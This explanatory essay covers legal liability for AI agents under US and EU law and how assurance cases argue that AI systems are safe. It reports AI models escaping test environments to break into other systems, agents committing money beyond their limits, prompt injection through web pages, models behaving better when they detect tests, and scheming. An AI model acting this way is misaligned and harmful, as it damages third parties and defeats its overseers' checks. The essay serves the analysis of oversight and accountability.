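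Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI lawyer, thinks this excuse can work only once. He argues that after several incidents, a company knows what its models can do, so another break-in would be at least "knowing". This argument probably proves less than he suggests. A car rental company knows that some of its customers will speed, but it does not know of or intend any particular offence. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of *recklessness*, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The CFAA already punishes reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

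Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Other experts suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat these intrusions as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, which would not require proof of criminal intent.

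### The Hawley–Murphy bill

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on the incidents on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley said the makers of AI agents, like those of any other product, should pay if they build them recklessly. Ohm told the senators that state tort law was flexible enough to cover many cases, but that the intent requirement could limit criminal prosecutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted developers to preserve AI agents' written reasoning and let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which would also give courts better evidence.

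The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its main terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Operators could also be liable, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. According to Murphy, executives might go to prison.

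For civil claims, this is close to ordinary negligence. Its main advantage is that it would create a clear federal duty to victims such as Z, whose claims might otherwise fail for lack of proximity. The bill would have to address the sentence in the CFAA that bars civil claims for negligent software design, or developers will rely on it.

The criminal part of Hawley's plan is harder to defend. Roll Call describes the plan as covering "reckless design", but a developer that *should have known* about a danger may have been careless without being reckless, and a prison sentence usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. The test of hacking ability would exclude few companies, since the most advanced models can all hack to some degree. A conviction could therefore depend almost entirely on what a jury thought were reasonable precautions, which the Singapore group of lawyers could not specify.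 It would be fairer to require recklessness for criminal penalties and only negligence for compensation.

When developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, users can run the models on their own computers and remove the safety limits. A court would have to decide whether limits that users can remove were ever a reasonable precaution. If they were not, liability might discourage companies from publishing weights at all.

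Most Republicans on the subcommittee were concerned instead about competition with China, which Rick Scott and Joni Ernst said the United States must not fall behind. President Trump has relied on voluntary promises, and on 29 September AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. The argument about China would be stronger against a general limit on AI development than against this bill, which would give a defence to developers that take reasonable precautions. Uncertainty about what is reasonable could still make developers more cautious than necessary.

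That defence would also leave some victims with nothing. Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for cyberattacks by their AI agents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He would also make these companies strictly liable if such an attack killed or seriously injured someone. Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), is likewise meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

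## Liability without fault: defective products and dangerous activities

Ohm and Trahan both want developers to pay for some harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. The law already imposes this strict liability on the makers of defective products and on people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities. In a product case, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In a dangerous-activity case, the claimant does not have to prove a defect, but must persuade the court that the activity is abnormally dangerous, which few activities are, and that the harm came from the danger that makes it so.

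### Reservoirs, explosives and AI agents

The rule on dangerous activities comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through disused shafts under it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868. Under the rule, someone who puts land to an unusual use by keeping something there that is likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage its escape causes.

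A company in Hugging Face's position would probably lose a claim under the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. An AI agent that gets out of a test environment and breaks into another company's systems resembles the water that escaped in that case, but English judges have since narrowed the rule. It protects interests in land, does not cover personal injury, and applies only if the defendant could have foreseen the type of damage.

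American law is more flexible. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

An AI agent that handles invoices meets neither condition. Training and testing the most advanced models is a better candidate, because only a few companies do it. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The Restatement's rule was designed for that situation, but a court would also need evidence that the risk of *physical* harm is highly significant. Most known incidents have involved money, data or computer access.

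### The EU's definition of a defective product

The European Union has relied on product liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853, adopted in 2024) replaces a 1985 law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still governs earlier products.

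Lawyers had long argued about whether software was a product under the 1985 law. The Directive defines it as one, even if customers only reach it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and in 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman who had followed a newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI agent that acts on a person's home or data is clearly a product. Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to classify, because the software is a product but the advice may only be information.

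A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including misuse caused by inattention. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product acceptable by listing everything that might go wrong, so Company Y's warning that its assistant may act unexpectedly would not by itself protect the company from liability.

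Suppose an AI agent that controls the heating in a house learns to save money by switching the boiler off when energy prices rise. One night it does so during a hard frost, and the pipes burst and ruin the floors. The householder has to show only that the public could expect a heating system not to shut down in a hard frost and that the shutdown caused the damage, without proving that anybody was careless. The Directive makes proof easier still through disclosure duties and presumptions, but a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

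Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Its preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A company can therefore be liable for an AI agent that worked perfectly when sold and learned the fault later. If learning changes a product substantially, the result counts as a new product, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

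The Directive may not cover harm that an AI agent causes during a developer's own tests, because a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the European debate about who is responsible for such harm.

### Whom an injured person can sue

An injured person can claim against several companies:

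- the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own brand, or builds one for its own use;
- the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model;
- a company that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service;
- the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU;
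- a distributor, and sometimes an online marketplace, that fails to identify one of these companies or its own supplier within a month.

If several companies are liable, the householder can recover the whole loss from any of them, and none of them can avoid this by contract. An ordinary deployer is not on the list, so a hotel that uses a supplier's AI agent without rebranding or modifying it can be liable only under other laws.

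If an AI agent is defective because strangers can take it over too easily, its manufacturer must compensate the injured person in full, even if a hacker started the attack. For example, a hacker can hide instructions in a web page for the agent to read and obey.

### Why most lost money falls outside

The Directive compensates only human beings, and only for some kinds of harm.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
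|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg | Yes, including lost wages | Personal injury |
| A companion chatbot causes a medically recognised depression | Yes, if the app is defective | Injury includes psychological harm |
| An AI agent deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes, if this causes a material loss | Destruction of private data |
| An AI agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No | Data used for professional purposes |
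| An AI agent commits its user to a $31,000 sponsorship | No | Pure financial loss |
| An AI agent leaks documents, and thieves use them to steal identities | No, though data protection law may help | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| An AI agent disrupts cloud provider Z's business | No | Z is a company |

Claimants can recover money lost because of a covered injury, but not *pure* financial loss, which occurs without such an injury. One reason is that the Directive covers the safety of products, not their usefulness, which is mainly a matter for contract law. Another is that a single software fault could cost millions of people small sums, leaving the manufacturer's liability with no obvious limit.

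These reasons apply better to boilers than to AI agents, many of which are built to spend or move money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the Directive will not change this. In theory, a bank's customer could at least have negotiated or refused the terms, but contract law does not help the identity-theft victims in Alice's case.

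### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Directive came into force on 8 December 2024, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In the last days before the deadline, it was unclear how many would meet it. If a state is late, an injured person cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the person might be able to claim compensation from the state.

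In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims based on fault rather than strict liability. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Those rules could have helped people who had lost money or suffered discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left such claims to the fault rules of each of the 27 member states.

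Some members of the European Parliament now want new legislation on AI liability, but the centrist parties that support the Commission's president are divided (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison with AI is fair, but the new product rules already cover an AI agent that starts a fire. New legislation would matter most for the financial and other losses those rules exclude.

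### Design defects in the United States

American product liability law is mostly state law. It distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so software disputes are usually about design or warnings.

Many states use the *reasonable-alternative-design* test. The claimant must show that a different design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at reasonable cost, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. This would be easy in the heating case, because a few lines of ordinary code could keep the house above 5°C whatever the AI agent decided. It would be much harder if the only fix were to train the model differently, because the claimant would need experts to show that the new training would have prevented the accident without making the AI agent much worse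 at its job. Some states, including California, also let claimants rely on what ordinary consumers expect, which is closer to the European approach.

The alternative-design test weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, much as Learned Hand's formula does for negligence. Strict liability for defective design is therefore less strict than its name suggests, although the claimant can focus on the product and need not prove what the developer's staff knew or did.

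Product liability applies to software only if a court accepts that the software is a product. American courts have traditionally limited the term to tangible goods and excluded services and ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eaten poisonous ones, because their complaint was about the book's contents.

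*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied a similar distinction to AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expression in it. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

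The ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, but its reasoning should apply better to AI agents than to chatbots. A developer can present a chatbot's conversation as speech, but would struggle to say the same of an agent switching off a boiler or deleting files. Software that is part of a physical machine is easier to classify as a product, as in the 2025 jury verdict against Tesla over its driver-assistance system.

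### The American proposals

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress that the Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The following month, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. If the law is unsettled, a government that wants liability to replace regulation has a good reason to support liability legislation.

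Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one such bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. Trahan released the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) as a discussion draft in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has published two model bills for legislators to adapt. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would extend state product liability law to the most powerful models. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would treat developing those models as an ultra-hazardous activity if they cause a catastrophe.

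| Proposal | Who would pay | What a claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any AI system, and some deployers | Negligent design or warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, and resulting harm |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers of AI agents | That the developer's AI agent caused the harm; reasonable care would be no defence |
| Institute's product bill | Developers of the most powerful models, and in some cases distributors and deployers | A defect that caused harm |
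| Institute's catastrophe bill | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused catastrophic harm |

The AI LEAD Act is less strict than its supporters' language suggests. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that its design and warning claims require negligence, and that only one of its four routes to liability is strict. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that the bill uses the alternative-design test but also allows claims for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, without defining that phrase. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a claimant who cannot explain how a model works.

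Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* deals well with missing defendants. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer would take its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, a deployer that had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system could leave the case. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in advance to receive legal papers.

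The Institute's catastrophe bill goes furthest, because it would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It would apply only if a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months. Any such threshold is arbitrary at the edge. If an accident killed 99 people and met none of the other criteria, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, which they would not have to do if one more person had died.

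### Weil's case for charging for uninsurable risks

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks ordinary compensation cannot deter the worst accidents, even under strict liability. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) sets out this theory and recommends combining strict liability for advanced AI with *punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow punitive damages even without malice or recklessness. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) draws on this theory and calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

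A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay $50 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the developer's model causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer and its insurers can expect to pay only $5 million of it. The remaining $95 million is an uninsurable risk, and liability gives the developer no reason to reduce it.

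Weil's solution is to collect the missing amount after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, such as an AI agent that seizes control of a power station but stops before causing a disaster. The punitive award would be

D = p × (L − A) ÷ q

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, A is what the developer and insurers can pay, and q is the probability of the smaller accident. If q is 1 in 50, D is $95 million ÷ 0.02, or $4.75 billion. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $95 million more a year on preventing such accidents.

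The logic is sound, but the award depends on p, which nobody can measure. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, their awards would differ by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $50 million of damage, the award in this example would be 95 times that. Such an award would also encourage developers to hide near misses, so the scheme would need strong reporting duties.

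### Objections and replies

The Singapore group's concern about unlimited liability applies to the Directive, which forbids financial caps on liability. The 1985 law it replaced let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. Supporters of strict liability answer that somebody bears the loss in any case. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) presents the argument that strict liability would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

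Another reply is economic. Suppose an AI agent is worth $30 million a year to its developer and users but causes strangers $40 million of harm a year, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the developer owes the strangers nothing and keeps selling the agent. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm, so it would have to redesign or withdraw the agent. This reply is weaker for products that also benefit strangers, for example by speeding up medical research, because the developer would pay for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits.

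The Directive partly answers the group's concern about careless users. It lets courts reduce or refuse compensation to people who were partly to blame for their own injuries, for instance by failing to install a safety update. That seems enough to keep users careful about their own safety. The rule does not reduce compensation for bystanders, so a pedestrian injured by a defect in a careless owner's robot can still recover everything from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then be able to claim a share from the owner under national law.

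Open models are a harder case because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them or supervise their use. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The Institute's catastrophe bill would instead make developers liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, this might discourage companies from publishing weights, which would make independent research harder. But the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, and the Institute's bill does not cover smaller models.

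Small firms may lack the money to defend themselves against even a weak claim. According to the UIC Law Library, opponents of the AI LEAD Act argue that unclear liability could deter startups. This criticism has some force because the bill counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, even if the system is for personal use. The Directive gives small software makers limited help. A larger manufacturer that uses their component can agree not to reclaim compensation from them, but injured people can still sue them. The Institute's bills protect small firms better by applying only to the few companies that train or control the most powerful models, and by cancelling contracts that pass those companies' liability to others. However, someone injured by a smaller developer's AI agent would have to rely on existing law.

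## How an assurance case argues that a system is safe

A company that could be liable for its AI agent can use an assurance case to show why it judged the risk acceptable. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) uses the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which describes an assurance case as an auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Test results alone do not qualify, because the document must also explain why passing those tests makes the system safe enough.

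### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the robot stops before it touches a worker". *Evidence* is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Most claims are too broad to test directly, so the argument divides them into narrower and narrower sub-claims until a piece of evidence can support each one.

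The *context* specifies which version of the system the case covers, where people will use it and what the words in the claims mean. *Assumptions* are statements that the case relies on but does not prove. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if a worker's body heat shows through their clothes. If the factory later issues thick insulated jackets, the machine may no longer be safe, even though every test report will still be accurate.

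Engineers often draw these elements as a diagram, with the top claim above and the evidence below. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE).

| Element | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) |
| Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded box) |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |
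| Context and assumptions | Separate symbols | Usually part of the claim or argument text |

GSN is well established in defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. But *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies more typically use ordinary prose, because their engineers don't have to learn a notation. Gaps are harder to see in a long prose document, and even a preliminary safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces ran to 200 pages. A diagram can still contain weak reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise a CAE case for an AI model because it supports the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

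### A small case for a purchasing AI agent

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to buy its office supplies. The agent can browse suppliers' websites, pay with a company card and send email. The top claim in the assurance case is that the agent will not commit the firm to spending more than a set limit without confirmation.

The context must define the terms in that sentence precisely. The limit is $500 per order, including tax, delivery and later instalments. Confirmation means a named manager has approved the supplier and the amount on her own phone. The AI agent commits money whenever it does something that obliges the firm to pay, even if no money moves at the time.

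The argument is that the AI agent can break the limit only by committing the firm's money, and that every way of doing so requires a confirmation the agent cannot supply. This gives three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software blocks any card payment that takes an order above $500, unless the manager has confirmed it | Inspection of the code; 2,000 automated payments just above and below the limit, some in foreign currencies or split into two | The supplier charges the amount shown at checkout |
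| The AI agent cannot produce a confirmation itself | Its access permissions; a report from testers who tried to forge a confirmation | The manager's phone is secure, and she reads what she approves |
| The AI agent has no other way to commit the firm's money | A list of its tools | The list is complete, and none of the other tools can create a debt |

The card block and the confirmation system are ordinary code outside the language model, so engineers can check them thoroughly.

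The third sub-claim is false because the AI agent has an email account, and an email accepting a supplier's $5,000 offer can bind the firm before anybody pays anything. Heyneman's AI agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship in a similar exchange of messages. The top claim therefore fails, even though the software handled all 2,000 test payments correctly. Assurance engineers call this kind of problem a *defeater*, meaning a reason why a claim may be false, or may not follow, even though the evidence is genuine.

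The simplest repair is to take away the AI agent's email account. If the firm wants the agent to negotiate with suppliers, it could instead hold every outgoing message until a second AI model has checked it for promises, and refer any promise above $500 to the manager. The second model will sometimes miss a promise, so the firm would have to weaken its top claim, for example to say that the agent exceeds the limit in at most 1 in 10,000 of the tasks in which a supplier invites it by email to do so.

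Anthropic made a similar mistake about access in its own testing. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it believed could have had internet access. The fourth was in a test that it had left out of that set. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

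### How many clean trials are enough

The weakened claim about email needs statistical evidence. Let *p* be the true failure rate, and assume that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

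The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The same rule gives the 7,500 test purchases in the earlier example of Learned Hand's formula. If one trial fails, the firm needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

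Running this many trials is often affordable for software. At 10 cents each, 30,000 trials cost $3,000. But even if the claim is true, a firm with 100,000 such tasks a year could still expect up to ten unauthorised commitments.

Physical systems are much harder to test in this way. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

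Even a good car would probably fail that test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths, on average, over 275 million miles. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of finishing without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers needed other kinds of evidence too. An assurance case can combine these different kinds of evidence. In the purchasing example, nobody needs 30,000 trials of the card block, because an engineer can read the code and see why it works.

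Machine-learning components rarely meet the strictest engineering targets without such help. Adler and Klaes point out that the strictest level in functional-safety standards allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. In 2022, models for common classification tasks typically made a mistake between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, even after developers took the usual precautions.

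### Why the trials may not be independent

Suppose the firm gets its 30,000 trials by writing 300 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the AI agent handles every version of a scenario in the same way, the firm has only 300 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 100, which is 100 times higher than it would be with 30,000 independent trials. The true figure probably lies between the two, but the firm cannot tell where without studying how similar the results are across versions of the same scenario.

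Conditions also change after testing. A new supplier may negotiate in a way that none of the scenarios covered. The model may change too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another company may update without notice. The 30,000 trials would then apply to a model the firm no longer uses.

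An adversary causes a different problem, because the formula treats failures as accidents. Suppose only one message in a million would trick the AI agent into exceeding the limit. Random trials would probably miss it, but a dishonest supplier who found it could send it every day. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), sophisticated attackers could bypass models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. The firm could hire skilled attackers and record how long they took to succeed, which would help show how much effort an attack requires, but not how often attacks will happen.

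A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so researchers try to measure its *evaluation awareness*. If the AI agent recognised 27,000 of the 30,000 trials as tests, only 3,000 would be good evidence of how it behaves in real use. The bound would rise to 1 in 1,000, and nobody would know which 3,000 trials to count. More trials of the same kind would not help much. Basing tests on real orders and checking the interaction logs after the AI agent starts work would be better. This problem affects the email check much more than the card block, which stops a payment whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

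### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. In 2024, researchers began serious work on adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority that year. Its researchers have since published outlines of safety cases, including one for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

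Companies use safety cases unevenly. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. But a company can have a framework without writing a safety case, because a framework describes the tests and safeguards the company intends to use as its models improve, whereas a safety case has to show that a particular system is safe in a particular setting.

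Anthropic made an early attempt at the second in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. It says that it obtained further unpublished evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review (METR, 2025).

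In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study was an outside assessment and did not require each company to make its own case. In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that most existing claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

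### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In their view, most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release because testers did not find any. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions the engineers made throughout its design.

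A proper assurance case would begin before training. The developer would list the hazards, remove those it could, reduce the rest and record who had accepted the remaining risk. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop adding precautions only when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, under which a company may omit any precaution that costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

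The York researchers illustrate the method by sketching a GSN case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazards. The model might help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might only pretend to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the case describes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

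They are right about timing, because a case that a company writes after training cannot influence how it trains the model. But the remedy is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An engineer can calculate roughly how a thicker fan blade will affect the damage from a bird, whereas AI developers cannot yet calculate how a change in training data will affect what a model does a year later. They will therefore still depend heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues cite a reduction in risk achieved by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which used training to cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A rate just under 1% would still be almost 100 times too high for the purchasing agent's email claim, and some of the improvement might come from the model recognising the tests.

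Their criticism of how researchers choose hazards is more immediately useful. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model could satisfy such a case and still encourage users' delusions by flattering them. Such a case would also do little to reassure the people whose identities thieves stole after the break-in by Alice's assistant.

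### An outside review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the structure of an assurance case. Its misalignment section makes eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that it had not noticed for eleven months, which shows that an assumption in a case can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

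On 20 October, METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

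Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

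The reviewers therefore accepted Anthropic's top claim and gave the same verdict, "low", but rejected much of the argument for it. The disagreement matters because models are improving quickly. An argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm may fail for its successor, whereas good evidence about safeguards might still apply.

Other reviews were also mixed. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

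Readers cannot check all of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

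### The Nimrod inquiry and cases written backwards

The main criticism of safety cases is that a company can write one to justify a decision it has already made. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, but it failed to identify the danger.

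Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and left many hazards unresolved. The 30-year record was also poor evidence of safety, because engineers had added in-flight refuelling long after the Nimrod entered service, and the earlier flights showed little about its risks.

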